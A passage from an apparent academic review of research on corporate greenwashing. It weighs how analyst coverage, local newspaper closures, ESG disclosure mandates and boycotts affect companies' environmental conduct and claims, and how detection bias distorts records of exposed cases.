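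These findings count against the pressure account, at least for pollution. If analysts mainly pushed managers to cut environmental spending and meet earnings forecasts, losing an analyst should have reduced emissions.

These results don't prove that lost scrutiny caused the increase in pollution. Derrien and Kecskes (2013), in *The Real Effects of Financial Shocks*, also used broker closures and mergers, and found that companies that lost an analyst cut their investment by 1.9% of total assets. They argue that investors know less about such a company and so charge more to finance it. Pollution controls are also an investment, so some companies may have polluted more because money was tighter, not because fewer people were watching. A drop in environmental questions is evidence that scrutiny fell, but it doesn't rule out tighter financing as the cause.

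Natural experiments also can't correct for a poor measure of conduct. Jing and colleagues note that earlier studies of analysts and CSR ratings conflict. Qian, Lu and Yu (2019), who also used natural experiments, found that analyst coverage lowered the ratings, while Dong, Lin and Zhan (2017) found the opposite. More recently, *Female Equity Analysts and Corporate Environmental and Social Performance* used broker closures to show that companies' scores fell more after they lost female analysts than after an equivalent loss of male ones. The effect may therefore depend on which analyst leaves, and it may also depend on the rating used. One widely used environmental score has a correlation of only −0.17 with toxic emissions, so a study that relies on it is mostly measuring something other than those emissions.

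### Why worse conduct and worse disclosure need not mean greenwashing

Analysts seem to affect what companies publish as well as what they emit. Benlemlih, Bitar and colleagues (2024), in *Financial Analyst Coverage and Corporate Environmental Disclosure*, found that greater analyst coverage improved the quantity and quality of environmental disclosure equally. The result held in a natural experiment based on broker closures and mergers, and in an instrumental variable analysis.

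The influence was particularly clear at companies that did a lot of environmental damage, which fits Kathan and colleagues' result for carbon-intensive companies. It was also clear at companies followed by more experienced, accurate and reputable analysts, and at companies that investors already knew well. That last finding is somewhat at odds with the emissions study, in which an analyst mattered most where there was little other scrutiny. Perhaps analysts can press for better disclosure only when they know enough about a company to notice what is missing.

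*Monitoring and Corporate Disclosure* (Irani and Oesch, 2013) found that the quality of financial reporting also deteriorated when broker mergers reduced analyst coverage. The effects were about ten times as large as those from ordinary regressions on the number of analysts. If the same is true of environmental claims, the small coefficients in the correlational studies may greatly understate analysts' effect on greenwashing.

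When a company loses an analyst, its disclosure and performance both get worse, so the gap between them can widen or narrow. The combined results therefore don't show that losing an analyst increases greenwashing.

| | Disclosure | Performance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| After, if disclosure falls more | 52 | 47 | 5 |
| After, if performance falls more | 57 | 42 | 15 |

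If a company's disclosure falls by 8 and its performance by 3, the gap between them halves, and a researcher would report that losing the analyst had reduced greenwashing. If disclosure falls by 3 and performance by 8, the researcher would report an increase. In both cases the company pollutes more and tells the public less. The emissions study and the disclosure study don't measure both outcomes for the same companies on a common scale, so their estimates can't show which case is more realistic.

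The details of the disclosure result only hint at whether companies greenwash more after losing coverage. A company that dropped its most damaging figures and kept the flattering ones would be disclosing more selectively. If the quantity and quality of disclosure decline together, the reports are probably getting thinner overall, which looks more like Lyon and Maxwell's silent company than their overclaiming one. The broker studies are good evidence that analysts restrain pollution and encourage disclosure, but they don't show whether analysts restrain greenwashing.

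### Greenwashing after a local newspaper closes

The most direct evidence comes from *When the Press Falls Silent* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which used greenwashing itself as the outcome. It compared companies across US counties and found that those affected by a local newspaper closure became significantly more likely to exaggerate their environmental performance. The finding held under other measures of greenwashing, other definitions of which companies a closure affected, and controls for local social and economic conditions.

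The increase was largest among big companies and those with strong reputations, which seemed more inclined to replace substantive disclosure with symbolic disclosure. It was smaller among companies short of finance. Xu and colleagues suggest that these companies had fewer resources or faced more regulatory pressure. The result makes it harder to argue that companies greenwash after a closure because they can no longer afford to do better.

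Large companies responded most, which may seem odd. National reporters, analysts and campaigners also watch them, so one local newspaper should matter less to them than to a small company nobody else writes about. The emissions study found the expected pattern for analysts.

This is probably because the two events remove different amounts of scrutiny. A broker's exit typically removes one analyst, whether the company had four or seventeen. A newspaper's closure removes all the articles it would have published, most of them about prominent companies. Lee, Wu and Bednar (2026), in *When the Headlines Fade, the Story Goes On*, counted the articles that seven declining newspapers published about 54 companies based nearby, and found that the average fell from 9.95 per company to 0.65. A small company that had never appeared in the local newspaper would have lost little by comparison.

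Lee and colleagues also studied how companies responded to such declines. Their sample covers 3,441 listed American companies between 1996 and 2014, some of them based in 76 counties where a newspaper closed, merged, stopped publishing daily or made a similar cut. After the decline, companies' CSR scores rose by an average of 0.35 points, or about 16% of a standard deviation. Scores rose more at companies with more national press coverage or more analysts, while companies with little of either cut back on CSR. Companies also issued more press releases about CSR, with a larger increase at those with more national coverage.

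Their explanation is that a local newspaper gives companies publicity as well as scrutiny. A company that loses both can save money by doing less, or it can look for attention elsewhere, which makes sense only if it has an audience there. One of the 20 executives they interviewed said the company now had to "actively push those stories through our own platforms".

The size of the average effect is uncertain. Newspapers declined in different years, so an ordinary regression may partly compare newly affected companies with ones affected earlier, which can distort the estimate. When Lee and colleagues checked for this, 81% of the weight came from comparisons with companies that were never affected, which is reassuring. But the overall estimate in that check was about 1.47 points, four times the main estimate.

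A higher CSR score and more press releases could mean real improvement, better publicity or both. Other evidence from newspaper closures suggests that better publicity is at least part of the explanation. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, found that nearby facilities incurred more penalties for breaking the law after a closure. The increase came mainly from facilities belonging to large companies and to companies that local newspapers had covered heavily. If the same companies were promoting their good works while their facilities broke more rules, that would be greenwashing of the kind Xu and colleagues report. But the two findings may describe different companies, because Lee and colleagues studied newspaper declines near headquarters, only 18 of 76 of which were permanent closures, while Heese and colleagues studied closures near facilities.

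### Could local economic decline explain the results?

Newspaper closures are a less convincing natural experiment than broker mergers, because a local newspaper depends on local advertising. When a town's main businesses struggle, they buy fewer advertisements, and the newspaper may fail. The same businesses may cut spending on pollution control while still publishing a favorable environmental report. A difference-in-differences estimate of the closure's effect would then include the effect of the slump. The economic controls in the greenwashing study reduce this bias, but statistics such as the unemployment rate can miss trouble at a single large employer.

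Heese and colleagues tested this explanation most thoroughly. They studied 33 daily newspaper closures that affected 1,357 facilities in 49 counties, using records of federal penalties for violations ranging from unsafe workplaces to pollution. Over the three years after a closure, penalties rose by 15.2% and violations by 1.1%, compared with facilities elsewhere. Among 862 facilities with emissions data, toxic releases rose by 18.3%.

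The direction of the penalty result is more reliable than its size. The average facility had 0.16 violations a year, so most annual figures are zero. Heese and colleagues added one to each figure before taking logarithms, and percentages calculated that way depend partly on the units. Their results also held with a method that avoids this problem.

Several of their checks bear on local decline:

- Facilities of prominent and less prominent companies usually operate in the same counties and so share a local economy, but the effect appeared mainly at the prominent ones. This is useful evidence, though the difference was significant only at the 10% level, and large companies may react differently to a slump.
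- Violations showed no unusual trend at affected facilities in the years before a closure. A gradual economic decline would probably have shown up earlier.
- The arrival of Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, took revenue from newspapers even in healthy local economies. Closures that Craigslist's arrival helped to predict were also followed by more violations.
- When Heese and colleagues assigned closures to random years, the effect almost disappeared. This shows that the timing mattered, but a slump at the same time could produce the same result.

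Workplace safety inspections did not increase after a newspaper closure, so the additional violations don't seem to result from closer inspection. The estimates are probably too low, because the data include only detected violations and detection becomes less likely with fewer reporters.

Jiang and Kong (2024), in *Green dies in darkness*, found that toxic emissions at plants in counties that lost a newspaper rose by 10% relative to the same company's plants in other counties, so a new company-wide policy can't explain the rise. The plants also emitted more per unit of output, so the rise did not come only from higher production. A slump would normally reduce output, although a struggling plant might also postpone maintenance and pollute more per unit. The effect was larger where there had been fewer newspapers per person, and the spread of online media did not offset it.

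These checks make it unlikely that local decline explains most of the effect on conduct. They don't automatically apply to greenwashing, since a plant's emissions are local and a company's environmental report usually covers all its operations. But this difference probably strengthens the greenwashing study. A large company earns much of its revenue outside any one county, so a local slump should affect it less than it affects a small company that depends on nearby customers. If local decline caused the increase in greenwashing, the increase should appear mainly in small companies, but Xu and colleagues found it mainly in large ones.

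### A larger response is not a higher level

The finding that large companies respond more to a newspaper closure does not show that they greenwash more, as the invented example from earlier illustrates. The affected companies' average score rose from 40 to 52. Suppose half of these companies are large and half are small, and that scores elsewhere rose by 6 for both sizes.

| Affected companies | Before | After | Change | Effect after subtracting 6 |
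|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 20 | 36 | +16 | +10 |
| Small | 60 | 68 | +8 | +2 |

The closure has five times as much effect on large companies, but they still greenwash much less than small ones afterward. With different starting scores, the same effects could leave them greenwashing more. Difference-in-differences compares a company with its own past, so whatever stays constant, including most of the difference in size between companies, cancels out. The design can therefore estimate how a given company responds to a little less scrutiny, but it can't rank large companies against small ones.

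Extrapolating from a small change in scrutiny to the difference between an obscure company and a famous one is also risky, because that difference is far greater than the loss of one analyst. The emissions study measures the effect of losing about one analyst over roughly a year, and Jing and colleagues chose a short period partly because other brokers tend to replace the lost coverage later.

In the inequality B > p × L, fame raises both the probability of exposure, p, and a company's reasons to look green, B. A broker merger lowers p but leaves most of B unchanged, so it is a fairly clean test of detection risk, and the evidence on pollution suggests that detection risk matters. But broker mergers can't show which of the two grows faster as a company becomes famous. Newspaper closures are harder to interpret even as a test of detection risk, because the newspaper was also a source of good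 publicity.

For the same reason, adding scrutiny need not have the opposite effect of removing it. In *Going green or greenwashing*, Peng, Anderson and colleagues studied listed Chinese companies between 2009 and 2020, as the government extended a national network of air-quality monitoring stations. Greenwashing increased in the short run, which they attribute to limited monitoring and enforcement. The stations measured air quality but provided no check on what companies wrote about themselves, so they may have made looking clean more valuable without making a false impression much easier to detect.

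## Records of exposed greenwashing and the problem of detection

Records of exposed greenwashing leave out every case that nobody noticed. For any group of companies,

rate of exposed cases = rate of greenwashing × chance of detection.

In an invented example, 10% of large companies greenwash in a given year, and outsiders catch 40% of those that do. Among small companies, 20% greenwash, and outsiders catch 5% of those that do.

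| | Greenwash | Chance of detection | Exposed | Greenwash unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 10% | 40% | 4% | 6% |
| Small companies | 20% | 5% | 1% | 19% |

Suppose large companies greenwash half as often as small ones but are eight times as likely to get caught when they do. They would then be exposed four times as often, and anyone who counted only exposed cases would wrongly conclude that they greenwash four times as often. To infer from a fourfold difference in exposure that large companies greenwash more, a researcher would have to show that they are less than four times as likely to get caught.

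Comparisons over time have the same problem. Suppose outsiders start to watch the small companies more closely, so that the chance of detection doubles to 10%, and the companies respond by greenwashing 15% of the time instead of 20%. The exposed share rises from 1% to 1.5%, even though a quarter of the greenwashing has stopped. A rise in exposed cases after scrutiny increases could therefore reflect more greenwashing or only more detection. But if exposed cases fall even though detection has become more likely, greenwashing must have decreased.

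### What the RepRisk database records

Akyildirim, Gozgor and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency and the Visibility of Misconduct*, studied how the number of exposed cases changes when a country makes ESG disclosure mandatory. Their cases come from RepRisk, a commercial database of company incidents reported in the media and other public sources. One of RepRisk's 28 issue categories is misleading communication, which includes greenwashing but also false advertising, fake grassroots campaigns and the promotion of medicines for unapproved uses.

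An entry in these records is an accusation and does not necessarily show that anyone lied. In one of the paper's examples, the BBC reported in 2019 that a campaign group had ranked Ryanair among Europe's ten largest emitters, although the airline called itself Europe's "greenest and cleanest". Both could be true, because an airline that carries enough passengers can emit less per passenger than its rivals and still be one of the largest emitters in total. A small airline could make the same claim without ever appearing in such a ranking.

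Another example is a *Forbes* article about plastic waste that named Coca-Cola, PepsiCo, Danone, Unilever and Nestlé. It said that companies' public messages emphasized recycling and shifted responsibility to governments and consumers. *Forbes* would have little interest in a regional bottler with the same message.

If critics sometimes make unfair accusations and aim them at famous companies, the record makes large companies look even worse. In the invented example, unfair accusations against 2% of the large companies that don't greenwash would raise the share of large companies with a recorded incident from 4% to 5.8%.

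The sample contains 99,661 annual observations of 7,939 companies in 53 countries between 2007 and 2021, and leaves out financial companies and utilities. In 3.9% of the observations, the company had at least one incident of misleading communication. About 80% of the companies never had one. The share varies enormously between countries:

| Country | Observations with at least one incident |
|---|---|
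| Germany | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom | 11.1% |
| United States | 5.7% |
| China | 1.2% |
| Pakistan | 0.1% |

Some of this variation must come from the kinds of companies in each country's sample. But German companies probably don't mislead the public more than ten times as often as Chinese ones. It is more plausible that German journalists and campaigners are freer to report greenwashing, and that an international database is more likely to pick up what they write.

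### After disclosure became mandatory

During the period, 27 of the countries made ESG disclosure mandatory. Akyildirim and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare companies in these countries with companies in countries without a mandate. The chance that a company had an exposed case in a given year rose by 1.1 percentage points, more than a quarter of the 3.9% baseline. Before the mandates, the two groups' trends had not differed significantly.

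The paper considers three explanations. Mandatory reports may give outsiders standardized figures to check a company's other claims against, so they catch more of the greenwashing that was already happening. Companies may greenwash more because they now have to say something about subjects they used to avoid. Or RepRisk may have changed how it collects or classifies incidents. Akyildirim and colleagues favor the first explanation and reject the idea that mandates deter misleading claims.

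Their data can't rule out that the mandates deterred greenwashing. If the mandates cut greenwashing by 20% and made detection 60% more likely, exposed cases would increase by 28% (0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28), almost exactly the increase they found. The same increase would occur if greenwashing stayed constant and detection became 28% more likely, or if detection stayed constant and greenwashing increased by 28%.

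To choose between the explanations, they looked at which companies and mandates accounted for the increase.

| Group | Change in the chance of an exposed case, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Larger half of companies in each country | +2.7 |
| Smaller half | −0.7 |
| Companies that at least one analyst follows | +2.4 |
| Companies that no analyst follows | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Mandates from governments | +1.2 |
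| Mandates from stock exchanges | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Companies that already published sustainability reports | +3.1 |

The increase occurred among larger companies and those followed by analysts, where scrutiny was strong. Akyildirim and colleagues attribute it to increased detection, reasoning that if companies had responded to the mandates by greenwashing more, they would have done so mainly where scrutiny was weak.

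The first of two problems with this inference is that large, visible companies face more legitimacy pressure as well as more scrutiny. A new law that makes every company publish ESG information could easily increase that pressure. A large company that now has to appear beside its competitors in the same format has more reason to exaggerate than a small one that few people will look up. Legitimacy theory and the detection explanation therefore both predict more exposed cases among large companies.

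The second problem would remain even if legitimacy theory were wrong, because an increase in greenwashing is easier to see where detection is more likely. Suppose a mandate leads an additional 5% of the large invented companies and an additional 20% of the small ones to greenwash, with no change in detection. Exposed cases rise by 2 percentage points among the large companies (5% × 40%) and by 1 point among the small ones (20% × 5%). The small companies responded four times as strongly, but the large ones look more responsive in the record. The split by size would therefore suggest that a change in detection explained the increase, even though detection hadn't changed.

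A general trend could also have produced part of the gap between large companies (+2.7) and small ones (−0.7). The regressions adjust for what happened in each industry and year, but not separately for large and small companies. Suppose mandates have no effect, but growing interest in greenwashing raises exposure by 4 percentage points among large companies everywhere and not at all among small ones. If half of the companies are large, the adjustment subtracts the average rise of 2 points from both groups, so in countries with mandates, exposure appears to rise by 2 points among large companies and fall by 2 among small ones. Such a trend can't explain why the average effect of the mandates is positive.

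The paper describes the decrease among small companies as insignificant, but the reported t-statistic is −2.9, which is significant at the 1% level. If the decrease isn't due to the general trend, it suggests that small companies actually misled people less, since a disclosure mandate is unlikely to make deception harder to detect. The mandates may have deterred small companies from greenwashing and made it easier to detect at large ones.

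### What the other tests add

The most useful additional test covers companies that had already published sustainability reports before their country required them. A mandate couldn't have made these companies start reporting, and standardized rules should have left them less room to be selective, but their exposed cases of greenwashing still rose. This fits the detection explanation fairly well, although the companies could still have changed what they said.

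A second test uses countries that introduced the environmental, social and governance requirements in stages. If companies mainly exaggerate where they have to report, accusations should increase only in the area that the new rule covers. They increased by 0.053 incidents a year in that area and by 0.106 in the other two combined, which is just as much per area on average. Akyildirim and colleagues take this as a sign that a mandate in one area attracts scrutiny to all of them. But a note to their results also describes the exercise as a placebo test, and in such a test an equal increase in the areas not covered usually casts doubt on whether the rule caused the increase at all. Perhaps journalists and campaigners in these countries were becoming more interested in corporate conduct for some other reason.

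Twelve of the 27 mandates took effect in European Union countries in 2016. Volkswagen's deception had come to light in September 2015, and governments adopted the Paris climate agreement that December. These events would probably have led European reporters to look harder for green deception in the following years even without the new disclosure rules.

Comparing mandates from governments with those from stock exchanges adds little. Only four places had exchange mandates, and two-thirds of their observations come from China. China's mandate dates from 2008 and the data begin in 2007, so there is very little data from before the mandate to compare with later years. Mandates that companies had to follow in full had about the same effect as those that let companies explain why they didn't comply.

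The increase was also larger in countries with stronger legal institutions, freer expression and more active civil societies, as one would expect if journalists and campaigners use the new reports to catch companies. However, campaigners who expose greenwashing also demand that companies be green, so an active civil society may increase the temptation to exaggerate as well as the risk of being caught. Effective government and the rule of law are less obviously connected to the pressure to look green, so those results are somewhat better evidence that detection explains the increase.

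The paper argues that a change in RepRisk's methods would not explain any of these patterns, because it would affect all companies alike. This reasoning seems hasty, because if RepRisk added more newspapers to its sources, the number of recorded incidents would rise mainly among companies that newspapers write about.

In their final test, Akyildirim and colleagues found that, over the three days around an incident, the company's shares fell by an average of 0.24% relative to its national market before the mandates and 0.40% afterward. The difference is only borderline significant (t = −1.7). For incidents they class as more verifiable, the average fall grew from 0.31% to 0.79%, a clearer change (t = −2.4). They conclude that the mandates made accusations more credible to investors.

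But "more verifiable" means RepRisk gave the incident at least 2 out of 3 for severity, novelty and reach, and reach measures news coverage. None of these scores measures how easily an outsider could check the claim. Investors would also sell more shares if companies had started to tell worse lies. And the test has no comparison group of companies in countries without mandates, so it can't rule out that investors everywhere became more sensitive to such accusations over the years.

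Share prices give some indication of the cost of exposure, the L in B > p × L. A fall of 0.4% costs the shareholders of a $10 billion company $40 million. If mandates raise both the chance of exposure and its cost, the deterrence model predicts less greenwashing. This is another reason not to interpret the increase in exposed cases as a failure of deterrence.

The average increase is less certain than the sample size suggests. A mandate applies to a whole country, so the 99,661 observations reflect only 27 policy changes. In a version of the analysis that compares each country with those that never had a mandate, and allows for correlation among companies under the same mandate, the average increase is not significant (t = 1.1). In this version, incident counts by company size show a borderline increase among large companies (t = 1.8) and a clearly significant decrease among small ones (t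 = −3.9). Better detection could plausibly explain much of the increase among large companies, but the study doesn't show how much.

### Environmental damage combined with better ratings

Keresztúri, Berlinger and Lublóy (2024), in *Environmental policy and stakeholder engagement*, flagged a company as a greenwasher in any year in which its Refinitiv environmental rating rose while it was causing environmental damage. The damage had to be public and cost more than $100,000, and either a court or regulator had to have held the company responsible or the company had to have accepted responsibility. This measure doesn't rely on accusations of greenwashing.

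One study applied a greenwashing measure to data from 2008 to 2020 on 1,218 large and medium-sized companies in the MSCI World Index, which covers 23 developed countries. The measure flagged 85 companies, or 7%, at least once. It flagged 40% of energy companies, 28% of utilities and no information technology companies.

The measure flags companies that may never have misled anyone. A chemical company could be flagged if it cleaned up nine of its ten plants, earned a better rating for it, and had a leak at the tenth. Refinitiv's scores are relative, so a company's rating can also rise because its competitors got worse. Keresztúri and colleagues describe 7% as a lower bound because companies hide much of the damage they do, but that holds only if every flagged company is really a greenwasher.

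The database also depends on exposure, although in a different way from RepRisk. Somebody has to discover the damage, and usually somebody has to prove who caused it. Keresztúri and colleagues suggest that strict regulation and heavy press coverage make damage by energy companies more likely to enter the database. Such a database will miss a small company's leak if no regulator investigates.

Large companies would score worse even if regulators found every leak. Suppose each plant has a 0.5% chance per year of an accident costly enough to count. A company with two plants has a 1% chance of at least one such accident, while a company with 100 plants has a 39% chance. The larger company is no more careless or deceptive, but it has more plants where an accident could put it on the record. The RepRisk measure has the same defect, since a company that makes more claims gives its critics more to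 object to.

This probably explains much of the study's relationship with size. The larger half of the companies by market value apparently account for 213 of the 231 flagged company-years, or 92%. As a company's sales doubled, its chance of being a greenwasher by this measure rose by about 1.1 percentage points, while the average chance was 1.5% a year. These results can't show whether large companies greenwash more per plant, per claim or per dollar of sales.

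The finding on investor attention goes the other way. Keresztúri and colleagues measured attention by the bid-ask spread, the gap between a share's buying and selling prices, which is usually narrow when many people trade the share. Companies with narrower spreads had fewer flagged years. Attention should make environmental damage more likely to come out, so companies that get more attention but have fewer exposed cases probably behave better. In principle, this is stronger evidence of restraint than more exposed cases would be of greenwashing.

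The result is fragile. The spread measures trading as much as scrutiny, and the number of analyst recommendations, a more direct measure of scrutiny, had no detectable effect. The full analysis also fills in missing data with statistical estimates. Only 4,587 of the 15,834 observations were complete, and the result for the spread was not significant among those (p = 0.34). The main result became stronger when the regression adjusted for general year-to-year changes, but lost significance in several other checks.

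Companies with more independent directors also had fewer flagged years, as did those in countries with higher recycling rates, which Keresztúri and colleagues use as a measure of public environmental awareness. The recycling result was more consistent. Environmentally aware citizens seem more likely to report pollution than to overlook it, so differences in detection can't easily explain why their countries have fewer cases.

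### Penalties for companies that talk better than they rate

If researchers could identify greenwashers without waiting for anyone to expose them, they could check how often the authorities catch large and small ones. Xu, Li and colleagues come closest to this in *DeepGreen* (2025). They used a language model to read the environmental sections of 9,369 annual reports that 3,123 Chinese companies published between 2021 and 2023. The model picked out environmental terms and judged whether each referred to a real improvement or was only symbolic. A company counted as a greenwasher if its share of substantive terms was above the industry average but its environmental rating was below the industry's average rating.

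Companies that met this definition were about 6 percentage points more likely to receive a penalty from the environmental authorities. The penalties were for breaking environmental rules, not for misleading anyone. The relationship differed by company size.

| Size of company | Observations | Coefficient on greenwashing | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6,312 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Medium | 2,679 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
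| Large | 374 | −0.61 | 0.57 |

Among small companies, greenwashers had about 44% higher odds of a penalty (coefficient 0.36). Among large companies, greenwashing did not predict penalties. Xu and colleagues suggest that reputation and a stable market position protect large companies, so that regulators pursue them only for serious violations. If so, regulators are less likely to catch large greenwashers than small ones, the opposite of what the invented example assumes. Journalists may focus mostly on large companies while regulators treat them leniently.

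The evidence for this is thin. The estimate is based on so few large companies that it is consistent with anything from a strong negative relationship to a positive one as strong as that among small companies. A simpler explanation is that the penalties include those of subsidiaries. A group with dozens of factories may get a penalty in most years whatever its annual report says, which leaves little variation in penalties for greenwashing to predict.

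The general relationship also doesn't show that the authorities detect greenwashing. Polluters get penalties and tend to have poor environmental ratings, so a measure that combines a poor rating with confident language could predict penalties through the rating alone. To find out whether the language matters, Xu and colleagues would need to compare companies that make strong claims with equally poorly rated companies that don't.

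### Estimating what stays hidden

Researchers who study corporate fraud have the same difficulty, and some have found ways to estimate how many cases go undetected. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2024) used the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had little reason to overlook problems that Andersen had missed. Existing fraud at these companies therefore became more likely to come out, whether or not anyone had suspected it.

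Suppose, with invented numbers, that fraud is exposed at 5% of Andersen's former clients and at 2% of comparable companies. If both groups committed fraud equally often, and the extra scrutiny caught every fraud among the former clients, then the true rate is 5% and outsiders normally catch only two frauds in five. If the new auditors missed some frauds too, the hidden share is even larger. But if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other companies, this method would exaggerate the amount of hidden fraud elsewhere.

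An estimate for accounting fraud wouldn't apply directly to greenwashing. Listed companies must have their accounts audited, and investors who lose money can sue. Environmental claims get much less systematic checking, so a larger share of greenwashing probably goes undetected. If every accusation in the RepRisk data were fair and outsiders caught a third of misleading companies, the 3.9% with an exposed case would imply that about 12% misled people in a given year. If outsiders caught only a tenth, the figure would be 39%.

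Other fraud researchers use statistical models with separate equations for commission and detection. Akyildirim and colleagues cite Wang's *Corporate securities fraud* (2013) for the point that observed cases combine these two hidden processes, but they don't estimate the processes separately. In outline, such a model has the form

P(exposed) = P(commits) × P(caught, if it commits).

Each probability on the right depends on its own list of company characteristics. The researcher estimates the coefficients that make the observed pattern of exposed and unexposed companies most likely, treating the unexposed ones as a mixture of the innocent and the undetected. Size can appear in both equations, so it could have a negative coefficient for commission and a positive one for detection. An ordinary regression would combine these two effects into one number.

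An exposure rate of 4% could mean that 10% of companies greenwash and 40% of those are caught, or that 40% greenwash and 10% of those are caught. To separate the equations for commission and detection reliably, a researcher needs a variable that affects only one of them. Ordinary scrutiny belongs in both, because a company that expects scrutiny may decide not to greenwash. An unexpected event after companies have made their claims is better, since it can change the chance of detection but not the decision to mislead.

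Suppose a regulator unexpectedly checked all the claims that the companies in the invented example made last year, and caught 80% of the greenwashers in both groups. The exposed share would be 8% among large companies and 16% among small ones, which reverses the order in the original record. If the researcher knew that the check was equally thorough for both groups, they could conclude that small companies greenwash twice as often, even without knowing the 80% figure.

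Disclosure mandates don't meet this condition, because companies can anticipate them and change what they say. Broker mergers and newspaper closures meet it only for claims that companies had already made. Checking a random sample of claims, with the same effort for obscure companies as for famous ones, would be a simpler way to avoid the problem. But it would be expensive, because it would mean investigating hundreds of companies that journalists have no reason to write about.

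## How companies respond when they are attacked

Two studies of what companies say after campaigners attack them seem to contradict each other. In one, companies facing a boycott issued more press releases about their good deeds. In the other, companies facing boycotts, protests or similar threats became less likely to mention an environmental honor they had received.

### More good news after a boycott

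In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) studied 221 boycotts that six national American newspapers covered between 1990 and 2005. The targets were listed companies, and the grievances included labor rights, the environment, racial discrimination and abortion. For the six months before and the six months after each boycott's announcement, they counted the press releases in which the company linked itself to something socially useful, such as disaster relief, environmental protection or the arts.

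To check whether all big companies were making more public statements, the study matched each boycotted company to one that was not being boycotted. The matched companies were similar in size, reputation and the number of good-news press releases they had issued before the boycott.

| Average number of good-news press releases | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boycotted companies | 2.42 | 3.37 | +0.95 |
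| Matched companies | 2.61 | 2.41 | −0.20 |
| Difference | −0.19 | 0.96 | +1.15 |

A boycott led to roughly one additional press release in six months, an increase of about 58% according to the regression estimate. The companies' other press releases did not increase, so their publicity departments weren't simply busier.

None of the later press releases mentioned the boycott. McDonnell and King argue that answering the campaigners would draw attention to the accusation and lend it credibility, while good news on another subject would dilute it. The company's statements can all be true, as in selective disclosure.

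Georgetown University's *Boycotts Convince Highly Reputable Companies to Increase Giving* reports that boycotts generally lead reputable companies to increase their philanthropy by up to 30 percent. But the study counted announcements, not total giving, so it doesn't show whether the companies did more good. A company that had given money quietly could double its announcements without giving any more. The press releases after the boycott were also not longer than the earlier ones, were not more likely to announce a donation, and did not announce larger sums.

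### Reputation, press coverage and habit

Companies can more easily ignore some boycotts, such as the one the American String Teachers Association called against Burger King in 1996 over a commercial that made cello players look nerdy. McDonnell and King expected companies to respond more strongly to boycotts that got more press. Each additional newspaper article was associated with about 14% more good-news press releases, after controlling for the company's earlier press releases and other traits. But the simple correlation between newspaper articles and good-news press releases was −0.02, so this result depends heavily on the control variables.

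The evidence on reputation is weaker than McDonnell and King report. They sorted companies into the top, middle and bottom thirds of *Fortune* magazine's ranking of the most admired companies, which is based on a survey of executives and industry analysts, and put unranked companies in a fourth group. They write that top-tier companies issued good-news press releases at a 30% higher rate than middle-tier ones. The coefficient in their table implies a difference of only about 9%, which is not statistically significant at conventional levels.

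A clearer pattern appeared when they allowed the effect of reputation to depend on habit:

| Good-news press releases before the boycott | Chance of at least four afterward, unranked company | Same, highly ranked company |
|---|---|---|
| None | Less than 1% | 8% |
| Ten | Nearly 70% | A little over 50% |

McDonnell and King argue that admired companies have more to lose, but feel protected if they have already publicized many good deeds. They call this "buffering".

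These comparisons include only boycotted companies, though. A company that issued ten such press releases in the previous six months would probably issue several in the next six even without a boycott, so the percentages reflect both the response to the boycott and the company's usual habits. The matched companies also had reputations, so including them could have shown whether a boycott changes the behavior of admired companies more than that of others.

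A boycotted company with ten times the assets of another issued about 27% more good-news press releases, but this result was borderline and weakened further once the analysis allowed for buffering. Size is more clearly connected to which companies get boycotted. McDonnell and King had trouble finding comparison companies within the same industry because the vast majority of boycotts target an industry's largest or most reputable company. This pattern may partly come from their reliance on national newspapers, which prefer stories about famous companies.

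### Silence about a real honor

Carlos and Lewis (2017), in *Strategic Silence*, studied members of the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, which recognizes the top 10 percent of companies for sustainability across a range of industries. They searched the members' sustainability reports, press releases and regulatory disclosures from 1999 to 2014 to see whether each had publicized its membership (LSE Business Review, *Strategic silence*).

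This is a good way to measure greenhushing because every company in the sample had an honor from an outside organization, which rules out the possibility that a company was silent because it had nothing to boast about. A company that said nothing about the index was not using good publicity, whether by choice or neglect.

According to the Alliance for Research on Corporate Sustainability, an academic partnership to which both researchers belong, companies became less likely to publicize their membership in the index when boycotts or protests threatened their reputation. This tendency grew stronger as the index became better known. Advanced Micro Devices, which makes computer components, joined the index in 2002 and promoted its membership for several years. In early 2006, an environmental group sued over the company's plan to build a campus in a sensitive watershed near Austin, Texas. The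 company then stopped mentioning the index for two years.

Carlos and Lewis attribute the silence to companies' fear that mentioning their membership while facing the accusation would look hypocritical. The membership was genuine and easy to verify, so the companies weren't worried that someone would prove the claim false.

The alliance also reports that large or well-known companies were more likely to go silent because campaigners targeted them more often. This could happen even if large and small companies responded to attacks in the same way. Suppose campaigners attack 20% of large companies and 5% of small ones, and 30% of the attacked companies in each group go silent. Attacks then silence 6% of the large companies and 1.5% of the small ones. Carlos and Lewis tested the role of environmental reputation, not size, so their study doesn't establish whether large companies are also more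 likely to go silent once attacked.

Lewis worries that campaigns against famous companies could slow the spread of good practices, which "really take off" when a company like Walmart adopts them. He suggests that campaigners may achieve more by working with industry leaders. His concern is reasonable, but the public may be better off hearing less about an honor that makes a company look better than it is. Lewis also mentions Volkswagen, which claimed for years to be a leader in sustainability.

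### Changing the subject

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they count different things. McDonnell and King counted companies' positive announcements on any subject, while Carlos and Lewis looked for one particular environmental claim. After a lawsuit over a watershed, a company could stop mentioning its sustainability award and start announcing gifts to local schools. McDonnell and King would count the new announcements, while Carlos and Lewis would find only that the company had stopped mentioning the award.

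The studies also concern different kinds of reputation. *Fortune*'s ranking measures general admiration, which is close to generic visibility, while a reputation for environmental performance is closer to domain-specific visibility. General admiration may give a company a reason to make reassuring statements, while a green reputation may make the environment the riskiest subject for them. Neither study tests this directly. The press releases in McDonnell and King's data cover enough subjects to check whether companies boycotted over the environment avoided that subject afterward.

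Timing could matter too. The boycotts ended in 2005, while the index study continued until 2014. If campaigners had become quicker to accuse companies of greenwashing by then, silence would have become safer.

### Utilities that overstated and understated

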